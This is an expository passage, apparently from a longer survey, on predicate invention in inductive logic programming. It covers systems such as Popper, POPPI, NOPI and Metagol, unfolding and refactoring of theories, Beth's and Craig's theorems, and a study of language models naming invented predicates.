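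Negation also reverses the effect of changes to the theory. Adding a rule for inv in the grandparent theory may make more pairs count as grandparents, but adding a rule that inv1 also holds of any structure with a small cone makes fewer structures satisfy f, which then requires all the cones to be red and none to be small. NOPI has to account for this reversal when it discards theories, so it only considers theories in which each invented predicate is always separated from the target by an odd number of negations or always by an even number. This also helps readers, who need to work out the direction of each predicate's effect only once.

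Two layers of negation are much harder to follow. For the rule "the largest piece is red", NOPI learned the following theory, shown here with S for a structure, P and Q for pieces, and M and N for sizes:

```
zendo(S) :- scene(S), piece(S,P), not inv1(P,S).
inv1(P,S) :- piece(S,Q), size(Q,N), not inv2(N,P).
inv2(N,P) :- size(P,M), red(P), N ≤ M.
```

The rules are easiest to understand from the bottom up. The predicate inv2 holds between a size and a piece if the piece is red and at least that big. The predicate inv1 holds between a piece and a structure if the structure contains some piece whose size does not satisfy inv2 with the first piece. The top rule requires a piece for which inv1 does not hold, which means a piece that is red and at least as big as every piece in the structure. NOPI's own output is even harder to read because the letter A stands for a structure in the top rule, a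 piece in the middle rule and a size in the bottom rule.

### Experiments with and without invention

Cropper and Morel tested POPPI in 2021 on tasks where invention should help and on others where it shouldn't. In one of the first kind, a robot had to learn to move right k times, with k between 4 and 24, and the only background predicate was a single step to the right. For 16 steps POPPI can use a theory with ten literals:

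```
f(V,Z) :- inv1(V,W), inv1(W,X), inv1(X,Y), inv1(Y,Z).
inv1(V,Z) :- right(V,W), right(W,X), right(X,Y), right(Y,Z).
```

Without invention, Popper needs a single rule with 17 literals. Cropper and Morel report that POPPI did far better, with similar results on the task of finding the kth element of a list. But they allowed at most five conditions in a rule, so Popper could not express the longer solutions. When it found no solution, they recorded the full two minutes as its learning time. They say that Popper also found no solution in time with a limit of 24 conditions, but the comparison still shows mainly that invention helps when the limits rule out a solution without it.

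For the tasks where invention should not help, they used ten programming puzzles about lists, with a limit of three minutes. The two systems had almost the same accuracy, and POPPI usually took longer:

| Task | Accuracy, POPPI | Accuracy, Popper | Time, POPPI | Time, Popper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a duplicate | 98% | 99% | 91 s | 48 s |
| Find the length | 100% | 100% | 25 s | 16 s |
| Check the order | 100% | 100% | 32 s | 35 s |
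| Find the last element | 100% | 100% | 4 s | 3 s |
| Check membership | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |

Cropper and Morel write that Popper was always faster than POPPI, but by less than a factor of two. This does not match their figures for membership and for checking the order, although POPPI took only half a second longer on membership. Unnecessary invention therefore added only a modest amount of time on these puzzles. Metagol, with the templates they gave it, scored only 50% on seven of the ten.

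Cerna and Cropper compared NOPI with Popper on 23 tasks that call for negating invented predicates, such as learning Zendo rules and properties of graphs and sets. Both systems could negate known predicates such as red, but only NOPI could negate invented ones, so the results measure the benefit of negating inventions rather than of invention in general. NOPI reached 100% accuracy on 22 tasks and 92% on the other. Popper scored 0% on 16 tasks, presumably because it returned no theory. On some problems, it proved almost immediately that its rule language contained no solution.

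On "all cones are red", Popper did return a theory, with four rules about things like which pieces touched and which stood upright. The theory was 55% accurate. NOPI took 12 seconds on that task and Popper took one second. NOPI's longest time in the published table was 71 seconds.

On tasks that did not need negated inventions, NOPI did worse than Popper. Cerna and Cropper explain this with a standard result of learning theory, the Blumer bound. In the form that Muggleton and colleagues use for Metagol, it states that a theory that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples m satisfies

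m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of theories that the learner considers. If invention makes that number a million times larger, the bound rises by ln(10⁶)/ε, or about 138 examples for an error of at most 10%. The learner also has more theories to search. Cerna and Cropper would like their system to detect when a task needs negated inventions, but Stahl's undecidability result suggests that it will have to rely on rough signs.

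These experiments measure how well and how fast programs learn, but none involved people reading the theories. When Stahl compared eleven systems in 1993, she included understandability among the qualities to assess, but she concluded that it could not be properly quantified and mostly noted whether the theories became more compact. Compactness is a poor substitute, as the robot task shows. The theory with ten literals is shorter, but its reader has to see that four times four steps make sixteen, while the long rule only requires counting. The experiments don't show which version people would find easier.

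### Useless, stacked and endless inventions

Researchers were still dissatisfied with invented predicates in 2026. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that the traditional methods are computationally difficult and that their predicates often lack a clear meaning. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and Hsu (2026) also call the predicates opaque and invention a critical bottleneck, and they have a language model propose predicates instead.

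A learner could invent a useless predicate by defining one that no rule uses or using one that no rule defines, so POPPI forbids both. POPPI also discards any combination of an unrelated rule with a theory that covers no positive examples. The added rule may cover some, but the original rules still contribute nothing. Cropper and Morel prove that discarding these combinations never removes the smallest solution.

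POPPI still wastes time on theories that are written differently but do the same thing. When it had to learn to move a robot right eight times, it tried an invented predicate that moves two steps, followed by two single steps. POPPI rejected that theory because it moves the robot only four steps. But it would still consider a theory that puts the same predicate between the two single steps, which also moves the robot four steps. Cropper and Morel suggest that the learner could avoid this by comparing theories after unfolding.

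Stacked inventions are harder on readers, because they have to interpret one unknown predicate before they can interpret the next. When Metagol learned great-grandparent from facts about fathers and mothers, it returned:

```
ggparent(X,Z) :- ggparent_1(X,Y), ggparent_2(Y,Z).
ggparent_1(X,Z) :- ggparent_2(X,Y), ggparent_2(Y,Z).
ggparent_2(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
ggparent_2(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

Here ggparent_2 means "parent" and ggparent_1 means "grandparent". Only "parent" makes the theory much shorter, since a rule with three conditions would make "grandparent" unnecessary. For the robot's 16 steps, Metagol invented predicates for two, four and eight steps, building each longer one from the one before. This keeps the number of rules small, but readers have to work up through every layer to tell what the top rule does.

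The user can prevent some of this by choosing the order of the tasks. If Metagol first learns parent from examples of parent, it can reuse that predicate, under the same name, when it learns grandparent and great-grandparent. Muggleton and colleagues note that the wrong order leads to additional inventions. The right order also speeds up the search, because the times for learning predicates separately are added together, while the time for learning two at once depends on the product of the number of possibilities for each.

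A learner can also keep inventing predicates forever. Stahl describes this risk in SIERES, a system that completes a rule with a new predicate when no known one works, then tries to learn a definition of the new predicate. If no known predicate is adequate for that definition either, it invents another. Suppose such a learner had CHAMP's task of defining grandmother from facts about parents. It would invent a predicate for the missing condition "female", fail to define it from those facts, and invent another predicate with the same examples to help define it.

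CHAMP stops when it detects this repetition, where the examples for the new predicate differ from those of the rule it came from only in the name. It also stops when the whole theory takes too many bits to write down. Metagol and POPPI avoid the problem by limiting the number of new symbols. Metagol allows at most log₂ m rules for m examples, so its limit depends on the data. The four-rule theory of great-grandparents therefore needs at least 16 examples, unless the user sets a higher limit.

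## Removing a hidden predicate and what that costs

A reader who can't make sense of a hidden predicate may be able to rewrite the theory without it. If the predicate has written rules and none is recursive, unfolding will usually remove it without changing any prediction. The rewritten theory is often longer, though, and sometimes far too long to read.

### Unfolding step by step

Hisao Tamaki and Taisuke Sato described unfolding in 1984 as a way to transform logic programs. To remove inv from a theory:

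1. Choose a rule with inv in its body, and choose one occurrence of inv there.
2. Make one copy of that rule for each rule that defines inv. In each copy, put the body of the defining rule in place of the chosen occurrence, with the variables matched.
3. Delete the rule you copied.
4. Repeat until no body contains inv, then delete the rules that define it.

For great-grandparent, the starting point is this theory:

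```
great_grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,D), inv(D,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Replacing inv(A,C) turns the top rule into two:

```
great_grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), inv(C,D), inv(D,B).
great_grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), inv(C,D), inv(D,B).
```

Replacing inv(C,D) in both rules gives four rules, and then replacing inv(D,B) gives eight, one for each way to choose a father or a mother three times. The theory grows from 8 literals to 12, then 20, and finally 32 after the rules for inv are removed.

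The second step needs care when the defining rule has variables of its own. Metagol's theory of great-grandparents, for example, contained these two rules, in which ggparent_2 means "parent":

```
ggparent(X,Z) :- ggparent_1(X,Y), ggparent_2(Y,Z).
ggparent_1(X,Z) :- ggparent_2(X,Y), ggparent_2(Y,Z).
```

To match ggparent_1(X,Y), the Z in the definition has to become Y. If nothing else changes, the new body contains ggparent_2(X,Y) and ggparent_2(Y,Y), which requires Y to be their own parent. The Y inside the definition is a different person and needs a new letter:

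```
ggparent(X,Z) :- ggparent_2(X,U), ggparent_2(U,Y), ggparent_2(Y,Z).
```

Here removing a predicate shortens the theory, from ten literals to eight.

### Counting the cost

A theory about n parent steps must cover 2ⁿ routes, because each step can go through a father or a mother. Without inv, each route needs its own rule with a head and n conditions, so the theory has 2ⁿ(n + 1) literals. With inv, the top rule has n + 1 literals and the definition has four, for a total of n + 5.

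| Parent steps | Rules without inv | Literals without inv | Rules with inv | Literals with inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (grandparent) | 4 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 (great-grandparent) | 8 | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,264 | 3 | 15 |

The long version also makes it harder to see that each step may go through either parent. This is obvious in the theory with inv, but a reader of the 1,024 rules can only establish it by checking that no combination is missing.

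The growth is much worse when each hidden predicate is defined using the one before it. Suppose g0 holds of anyone who is royal or noble, g1 of anyone whose parents both satisfy g0, g2 of anyone whose parents both satisfy g1, and so on up to g8. Ten short rules define all nine predicates. Without g0 to g7, the definition of g8 has to mention all 256 ancestors eight generations back, each of whom may be royal or noble, which takes 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) rules. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025), in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, describe a similar construction for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field such as medicine. The hidden predicates in their construction count the levels of a tree in binary, and removing them can produce a result whose size grows like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)). The paper also reports that this is the worst possible case, provided a finite result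 exists.

But an invented predicate can also make a theory longer. With inv, the theory of grandfathers has seven literals:

```
grandfather(A,B) :- father(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Unfolding gives a theory with six:

```
grandfather(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).
grandfather(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

### A rule of thumb

Take a predicate with a single rule that has b conditions, and suppose that the theory uses it u times. Keeping it costs u literals for the uses and b + 1 for the definition. Removing it costs u × b, because each use becomes b conditions. The predicate therefore shortens the theory only if u × b is greater than u + b + 1:

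| Conditions in the definition | Uses needed to shorten the theory |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or more | 2 |

*Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis* (Dumančić, Guns and Cropper, 2020) uses the same inequality to discard useless candidate predicates. It defines u as the number of rules in which the predicate fits, but u should be the number of occurrences. If u counted rules, the inequality would reject the predicate that moves a robot four steps, because only one rule uses it. That rule uses it four times, and the predicate cuts that theory from 17 literals to 10.

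A predicate defined by several rules needs fewer uses to shorten a theory, because removing it replaces each rule that uses it with several. If the predicate has two one-condition rules, as inv does, it always shortens the theory when some rule uses it twice. If only one rule uses it, and only once, it shortens the theory only when that rule has at least four other literals, counting the head. The grandfather rule has two, so inv does not shorten the theory if it is used only there.

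So a reader can usually remove a predicate that has one rule and one use, such as ggparent_1, and keep one that has several rules and appears twice in the same body. In other cases it is worth counting.

The count treats every literal as equally hard to read, so the decision should also depend on what the reader knows. Someone who sees the name "parent" in the grandfather theory hardly needs to read its definition, and can reasonably keep it even though it makes the theory one literal longer. A predicate such as h, which groups mothers with the children of fathers, has to shorten the theory much more before it is worth learning. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether people do better with a shorter theory.

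### Restructuring a finished theory

Folding, the reverse of unfolding, replaces a group of conditions with a single predicate defined by those conditions. Dumančić and colleagues give the example of a program that builds a pillar from Lego bricks by placing a brick, moving right, placing three bricks on top of each other, moving left and placing another brick. If a new predicate, ver, replaces the three conditions that stack the bricks, the body shrinks from seven conditions to five.

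Their system, Knorf, looks for such predicates throughout a finished theory:

1. Knorf unfolds the theory until its bodies contain only predicates that the user supplied.
2. It collects groups of conditions that share variables, and makes each group the definition of a candidate predicate. In the experiments a group had two or three conditions.
3. It folds the candidates into the theory and repeats the process on the result, so that later candidates can build on earlier ones.
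4. A constraint solver chooses the candidates that give the smallest theory with the least repetition.

Unfolding the new theory must give the same rules as unfolding the old one. This guarantees that the predictions stay the same, whereas no program can decide in general whether two differently written theories make the same predictions.

Dumančić and colleagues tested whether Metagol learned better from background knowledge that Knorf had restructured. On 130 tasks about transforming strings, such as turning a name into initials, restructuring eventually made accuracy four times as high and cut learning time by about a third. On Lego tasks, restructuring helped when the background knowledge came from at least 1,000 earlier tasks, but slightly reduced the number of tasks solved when there was little background knowledge. They suggest that in those cases Knorf had removed predicates Metagol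 could have used. They measured only how well a program learns and left readability to future work.

Knorf gives each new predicate exactly one rule, so it can't invent inv, which needs one rule for fathers and another for mothers. In the eight rules for great-grandparents, adding a single predicate with only one rule saves at most one literal. For example, "maternal grandfather" fits into four of the rules and reduces the total from 32 literals to 31, whereas inv reduces it to eight.

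Liu, Cerna and colleagues (2024) introduced MaxRefactor, a successor to Knorf, in *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation*. They prove that finding the smallest restructured theory is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In one test, MaxRefactor reduced a program from 700 literals to 630 within five minutes, but took 2,440 minutes to find a version with 623 and prove that none was smaller. Given ten minutes per program, it compressed the string programs by 53% more than Knorf on average. MaxRefactor can't define a new predicate recursively or in terms of another new predicate.

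MaxRefactor's new predicates are also harder to interpret. Knorf's groups of conditions share variables, and MaxRefactor deliberately uses groups that share none. In the family example, it would not look for a predicate for "A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B". It would look for this one:

```
aux(A,B,C,D) :- parent(A,B), parent(C,D).
```

A rule can then use aux(A,C,C,B) to connect the two steps. Liu and colleagues prove that such predicates can always match or beat the best result with other one-rule predicates. But aux only combines two unrelated statements, so it doesn't represent a concept that a reader could find.

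In their largest worked example, adding a predicate with seven arguments cuts a program from 30 literals to 22. Muggleton and colleagues instead measure textual complexity by counting every occurrence of a predicate, function symbol or variable. By that measure, the same change lengthens the program from 71 symbols to 92, because each use of the new predicate has to list seven variables. Someone restructuring a theory for human readers should therefore not minimise literals alone.

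### Where unfolding fails

As with add in the theory of multiplication, unfolding never removes a recursive predicate. With ancestor, it only produces longer and longer rules:

```
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), ancestor(C,B).
```

Replacing ancestor(C,B) in the last rule gives a rule for grandparents and another rule that still contains ancestor:

```
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
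ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,D), ancestor(D,B).
```

Each further round adds a rule for one more generation and leaves ancestor in the body of the last rule. A reader can stop at some point and delete that last rule, but then the theory is wrong for longer lines of descent. For example, the relation royal_ancestor holds between a monarch and an ancestor who was also a monarch. A version in terms of fathers and mothers needs 62 rules and 444 literals to cover five generations, while the version with ancestor and inv covers any number of generations with five rules and 13 literals.

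Negation can also block unfolding. In the theory that Cerna and Cropper's system learned for "all cones are red", f holds of a structure if inv1 does not, and inv1 means "has a cone that is not red". Unfolding inv1 would produce "not (cone(X,C), not red(C))", but an ordinary rule can't negate a group of conditions. The extra variable C causes the problem. If inv(A,B) means "A is B's father or mother", there is no extra variable, and "not inv(A,B)" unfolds to "not father(A,B), not mother(A,B)".

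Ontologies have the same problem with recursion. Ontology researchers call the removal of a symbol "forgetting". The result must not contain the symbol, but must keep every consequence that does not mention it. In an example from Jung and colleagues, restated here for families, an ontology states that every monarch is a human and that every human has a parent who is a human. Forgetting "human" leaves the consequences that every monarch has a parent, a grandparent, a great-grandparent and so on. No finite set of statements about monarchs and parents has exactly these consequences.

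Jung and colleagues list several ways to deal with this. A tool can keep only the consequences up to a chosen depth, extend the language with an operator that means roughly "and so on forever", or add an auxiliary symbol to the result, which gives the reader another hidden predicate. They add that the practical answer is often to keep the symbol that causes the problem.

### Padoa's test and Beth's theorem

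Unfolding can use only the rules the learner wrote, so it may fail to remove a predicate that has an explicit definition, meaning a formula in the observed vocabulary that holds in exactly the same cases. For example, a recursive program for inserting an element into a sorted list never unfolds completely, even though "a rearrangement that is in order" describes the same relation.

In 1900, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa proposed a way to show that a predicate can't be explicitly defined using a given set of other predicates. A model of a theory is a set of individuals, together with a choice of where each predicate holds, that makes every statement of the theory true. A hidden predicate has no explicit definition in terms of the observed predicates if two models with the same individuals agree on every observed predicate but differ on the hidden one. A formula that uses only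 observed predicates would give the same answers in both models, so it can't match the hidden predicate in both.

Suppose that a theory contains a hidden predicate q and two statements:

∀x∀y (q(x) → ¬parent(x,y))

∀x (¬q(x) → ∃y parent(x,y))

That is, nobody with q has a child, and everybody without q has one. Two models with the same parent relation must also have the same q, because whether a person has children determines whether q holds. So q can be explicitly defined as ¬∃y parent(x,y), or "childless", although neither statement alone gives the full definition.

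The opposite result holds for the grandparent theory with inv if its rules are read as ordinary "if" statements, without the closed world assumption. On this reading inv has no explicit definition, because the rules require it to include every father and mother but don't exclude anybody else. For example, say John is the father of Harry, Harry is the father of Sam, and John is Sam's grandparent. In one model, inv holds between John and Harry and between Harry and Sam. In another, it also holds between John and Sam. All three rules are true in both models, and the models agree on father, mother and grandparent.

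*Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) gives the pattern for predicates that a theory narrows to a few possible meanings without explicitly defining them. Suppose a theory states only that q holds either of exactly the females or of exactly the others. Padoa's test shows that q has no explicit definition, because the first option can be true in one model and the second in another. A reader still knows that q means one of these two things.

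Evert Beth proved in 1953 that Padoa's test never misses a case in first-order logic, whose quantifiers range over individuals. If no two such models exist, the hidden predicate is implicitly definable, and Beth's theorem guarantees that it also has an explicit definition. In symbols, if a theory T and the observed predicates fix P, there is a formula φ without hidden predicates such that T implies

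∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)).

A proof of implicit definability can also produce the formula, with the help of Craig's interpolation theorem. The theorem states that if F implies G, there is a formula "between" them, implied by F and implying G, whose predicates all occur in both. Heuer and Wernhard (2024), in *Synthesizing Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs*, set out the method:

1. Make a copy T′ of the theory in which every hidden predicate has a new name, so that P becomes P′.
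2. Since the observed predicates fix P, the theory and its copy together imply that P(x) and P′(x) agree.
3. It follows that "T and P(x)" implies "if T′ then P′(x)". The two sides share only observed predicates.
4. The interpolation theorem supplies a formula φ(x) between them, in the observed vocabulary.
5. T and P(x) together imply φ(x). Changing the new names back shows that T and φ(x) together imply P(x). So φ(x) is an explicit definition of P.

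For propositional logic, which has no variables for individuals, *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) points out that every step except finding the interpolant is quick.

Beth's theorem does not limit the length of the definition. Van Benthem observes that a definition may be too unwieldy for people to use, and suggests that an explicit reduction constrains us only if somebody can grasp and manipulate it. The hidden predicate in the childless example can be replaced with a word everybody knows, but another might need a page-long definition that nobody can follow, even though every predicate in it is familiar.

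### Why logic programs need a different result

Programmers read rules under the closed world assumption, not as plain "if" statements. A program then describes its least model, in which a fact holds only if it follows from the rules. In the example with John, Harry and Sam, the least model leaves out inv(john,sam), and inv covers exactly the fathers and mothers.

One way to express this in first-order logic is to turn each definition into an "if and only if" statement, which logicians call Clark's completion. For inv this gives

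∀x∀y (inv(x,y) ↔ father(x,y) ∨ mother(x,y)),

and Padoa's test can no longer find two models that differ. But completion is not enough for recursive predicates. Imagine two individuals, a and b, where the only fact is parent(a,a). By the completed definition, ancestor(a,b) holds if and only if ancestor(a,b) holds, so a model may include it or not. The least model leaves it out. No person is their own parent, but with a predicate such as "links to" for web pages, loops of this kind are common.

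In least models, the parent facts determine ancestor, but no first-order formula about parents defines it, so Beth's theorem does not apply there. Suppose some formula φ(x,y) did define it. Consider φ(a,b) together with the infinite list "a is not b's parent", "a is not b's grandparent", and so on. Any finite part of this collection can be true, because b can descend from a at a greater distance than that part mentions. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, the whole collection can also be true. Then φ(a,b) holds although no line of descent leads from a to b, so φ does not define ancestor. The same conclusion holds for finite families, but needs a different proof.

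Heuer and Wernhard prove a version of Beth's theorem for answer set programs, a kind of logic program that may have several intended models or none. They replace ordinary equivalence with strong equivalence, which requires two programs to give the same results whatever rules or facts one adds to both. For example, a program containing only the rule that parents are ancestors produces no facts, just like an empty program, but the two are not strongly equivalent because their results differ once someone adds a fact about parents.

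Given programs P and Q and a list of permitted predicates, one method tests whether some program R that uses only those predicates can replace Q alongside P. It translates this into a question of first-order logic and, when the answer is yes, constructs R from an interpolant. In one example, Q requires a relation to be transitive, as ancestor is, and uses a helper predicate c(X,Y,Z) to mark each link from X to Y followed by a link from Y to Z. The method returns a program that states the requirement without c.

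For this to work, P has to specify both when c holds and when it does not. Heuer and Wernhard note that complete specifications like this seem necessary for this kind of rewriting. A user who wants to remove a helper predicate this way may therefore have to write out the "only if" half that people normally leave implicit in a logic program.

### Craig's theorem and the Ramsey sentence

Philosophers of science have asked the same question about theoretical terms such as "electron", which refer to things nobody observes directly. In 1958, Carl Hempel called one form of it the theoretician's dilemma. Theoretical terms seem unnecessary if they fail to fulfil their purpose, but also if they succeed, because they then connect observations with each other, and a theory could state those connections directly.

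The logician William Craig had published a theorem in 1953 that seemed to support this conclusion. It is a different result from his interpolation theorem. Suppose that a computer program can list everything that follows from a theory. Then there is a set of axioms in the observed vocabulary alone that has the same observable consequences, and a program can always decide whether a given statement is one of them. The construction is simple:

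1. List the consequences that contain only observed predicates: B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on.
2. In place of each Bₙ, use n copies of it joined by "and", so that the third axiom is B₃ ∧ B₃ ∧ B₃.
3. To check whether a statement is an axiom, count its copies and compare it with that entry in the list.

The copies add no information and only show how far down the list to look. Without them, a program looking for a statement that isn't on the list might search forever.

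Craig's theorem removes predicates but usually makes the theory infinite, the reverse of Kleene's theorem, which adds predicates to make a theory finite. For royal_ancestor, the axioms would include a statement for each number of generations, listed among the other consequences. If the statement about great-grandparents were number 5,000 in the list, its axiom would repeat it 5,000 times. Three rules with the word "ancestor" are easier to understand. Ernest Nagel also objected, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), that one can't write down the axioms without first knowing the consequences they are meant to organise. In practice, this means keeping the original theory.

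Hempel himself replied that theoretical terms support probable inferences as well as deductions. Suppose a theory states only that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at 30°C. If a sample has the first three properties, a chemist will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and keep it cool. But the theory gives no sufficient condition for being phosphorus, so none of these properties strictly implies another. Craig's method would therefore keep none of the connections the chemist relies on. Removing a hidden predicate could lose the same kind of connection if its rules give its effects but no sufficient condition for it.

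Frank Ramsey's method, from a paper he wrote in 1929, keeps the structure of the theory. It replaces each theoretical term with a variable and states that something fits. For the grandparent theory, again with plain "if" statements, the Ramsey sentence is:

∃R ∀x∀y∀z [(father(x,y) → R(x,y)) ∧ (mother(x,y) → R(x,y)) ∧ (R(x,y) ∧ R(y,z) → grandparent(x,z))]

Some relation R includes all fathers and mothers and, applied twice, links a person to a grandchild. This sentence has the same observable consequences as the original theory. In this case it is even equivalent to the four rules without inv, because if any R fits, so does the smallest one, which is "father or mother".

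The Ramsey sentence is no easier to read than the theory with inv, since R appears in all the same places. But it makes explicit that readers of the original theory know only that some relation fills the role of inv.

Quantifying over relations or sets also makes more predicates definable. Muggleton and colleagues write that recursion is strictly necessary to represent infinite concepts such as ancestor. This is true of ordinary logical rules, but Gottlob Frege gave a definition without recursion in 1879. In family terms, A is an ancestor of B if B belongs to every set that contains all of A's children and all the children of its own members. It uses only parent and the idea of a set, but most readers would find it much harder than the two recursive rules.

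The mathematician Max Newman raised a well-known objection to Ramsey's method in 1928, when he was arguing against Bertrand Russell. The claim that some relation with a certain structure exists is very weak, because with enough individuals, one can nearly always pair them up to fit. A Ramsey sentence with true observable consequences is therefore almost certain to be true, whether or not the theory is right about anything hidden. In 1965, Hilary Putnam answered Craig's theorem with a different argument. He argued that scientists use a word such as "virus" because they want to talk about viruses, and a theory that only predicts observations does not do that, even if its predictions are perfect.

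David Lewis proposed in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) that a theoretical term names the only thing that does what the theory describes. The plain "if" statements do not single out one relation for inv, because a relation that also links John to Sam fits them equally well. Under the closed world assumption, only the smallest relation that fits counts, so Lewis's method gives "parent", as expected.

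## Giving hidden predicates names

If a reader decides to keep a hidden predicate, somebody has to name it, and a poor name can mislead, as "collaborated on" does for r_1_1. The earliest systems left naming to the user. Since 2023, several groups have tried using large language models to choose names, and one recent system has the model name each predicate as it is invented.

### Asking a user or an expert

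De Raedt and Bruynooghe (1992), in *Interactive Concept-Learning and Constructive Induction by Analogy*, made naming part of the learning process. Their system, CIA, works with a learner called CLINT and keeps a store of rule templates similar to Metagol's metarules. Suppose that one template is P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Z), R(Z,Y). Following Stahl's description of the method, CIA would handle an example of great-grandparent like this:

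1. CLINT turns the example into a starting rule, say great_grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,D), mother(D,B).
2. CIA matches the two conditions of the template to the first two conditions of this rule.
3. The result links A to D, not A to B, so it cannot be a rule for great-grandparents. CIA therefore shows the user new(A,D) :- father(A,C), father(C,D) and asks whether to accept this as the definition of a new predicate.
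4. A user who accepts it also names it, perhaps "paternal grandfather".

Another system, FOCL, adds a group of conditions to a rule when no single condition improves the rule, and it stores each such group. It waits until learning is over to show the groups to the user, who can name them and add them to the background knowledge. Stahl notes that new predicates make the theory larger in both systems, because neither uses them to rewrite its existing rules.

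Both systems rely on a user who recognises the concept, which for specialised subjects means an expert. Gentili and colleagues mention, for example, that Kobayashi and Furukawa built databases about cello playing to help performers name new rules. The program had found these rules by abduction, reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it.

Naming predicates by hand does not scale well, because each name requires someone who knows the subject and can read logical rules. The work is slower when invented predicates are defined in terms of other invented predicates, and a predicate such as buildWall_1 may need a new name when more data arrive. A learner could instead take names from a list prepared in advance, but Gentili and colleagues point out that whoever writes the list would have to know which predicates the learner will invent and how many arguments each will have.

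### A pipeline of language models

Gentili and colleagues handed the whole job to language models, and believe they were the first to study this problem. Their method has three steps:

1. Each model receives the rules, with placeholders such as h0 for the hidden predicates, and suggests one name for each. It does this three times, because its answers vary.
2. Each model chooses the best of its own suggestions.
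3. Several models act as judges and score every chosen name. A correct and precise name gets 1, a correct but too general name gets 0.5, and a wrong name gets 0. The name with the highest total wins.

Gentili and colleagues tested seven models. Four of them also served as judges: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and Command R+ from Cohere. The other three, Llama 3.2, Falcon3 and FalconMamba, are small enough to run locally. For most of the tests, the researchers took rules with known names and replaced the names with placeholders. The table shows how many final names the researchers counted as correct.

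| Rules | Predicates to name | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini | Command R+ | Llama | Falcon3 | FalconMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Family | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grandparent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cousins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Least common multiple | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

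The family rules defined parent, grandparent, common ancestor, sibling and cousin. Llama named the grandparent predicate "ancestor" and the cousin predicate "full sibling", and it rewrote most of the rules in one of its three attempts. FalconMamba used "ancestor" for three predicates and named the cousin predicate "h3", the placeholder for siblings. Falcon3 named only one predicate. Gentili and colleagues suspect that it misread their instruction to give only "ONE" suggestion for each predicate.

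Some of these failures occurred because the model did not follow instructions. FalconMamba at first only repeated the placeholders on the arithmetic rules. When Gentili and colleagues asked about one predicate at a time and filled in names for the earlier ones, it got 11 of 16 right. The same change lowered Falcon3's score from 12 to 10 and Llama's from 9 to 8. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failures of the weakest are poor evidence about current models.

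### Definitions, uses and judges

The results for the least common multiple are more informative, because even fairly strong models failed. The rule was:

```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) :-
    G(X,Y,V), greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W), H(V,W,Z).
```

G stands for multiplication and H for division. For 4 and 6, G multiplies the two numbers to get 24, and H divides 24 by their greatest common divisor, 2, to get 12. Six of the seven models named both operations correctly in the arithmetic rules, where multiplication and division have definitions. Only two did so in this rule, which has no such definitions, so a model has to work out what G and H mean from how the rule uses them.

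Gemini suggested "find least common multiple intermediate" for G. That name describes where the predicate occurs and not what it computes, so it is hardly better than r_1_1. The model judges nevertheless preferred it to "multiply". To check the judges, Gentili and colleagues asked 14 people to score the same names:

| Correct meaning | Suggested name | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (family rules) | parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
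| | ancestor | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sibling (cousins rule) | siblings | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| | different parents | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Multiplication (least common multiple) | compute product | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| | find least common multiple intermediate | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Division (least common multiple) | divide | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| | compute lcm from gcd | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Divisor (arithmetic) | is divisor | 0.50 | 0.75 |
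| | is divisible by | 0.75 | 0.50 |

People's and models' ratings agreed on most of the easy cases. In the co-authors example, both rated "coauthors with common paper" above "coauthors". Where the ratings differed, the people were usually right. The models may have done worse partly because they had suggested many of the names themselves. Command R+ had proposed "different parents" for siblings, and as a judge it gave that name full marks and gave "siblings" zero.

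The divisor example shows a different weakness. GPT-4o gave full marks to both "divides" and "is divisible by", although they take their arguments in opposite orders (3 divides 12, but 12 is divisible by 3), and only half marks to "is divisor". This is like accepting both "parent of" and "child of" as names for inv. The official answers are also flawed here, because Gentili and colleagues counted o3-mini's suggestion, "divides", as wrong, although "3 divides 12" means the same as "3 is a divisor of 12".

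The people were also lenient. Four of the 14 gave "ancestor" full marks as a name for parent, and another four gave it half marks. Half marks are defensible, since every parent is an ancestor, but a reader who saw "ancestor" in the grandparent theory would expect the theory to accept great-grandparents too.

The pipeline benefited from using several models, because it is easier to recognise a good name than to think of one. Only the two OpenAI models suggested the name "lcm" for one of the arithmetic predicates, but all four judges gave it full marks once it was on the list.

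### Textbook rules and real chemistry

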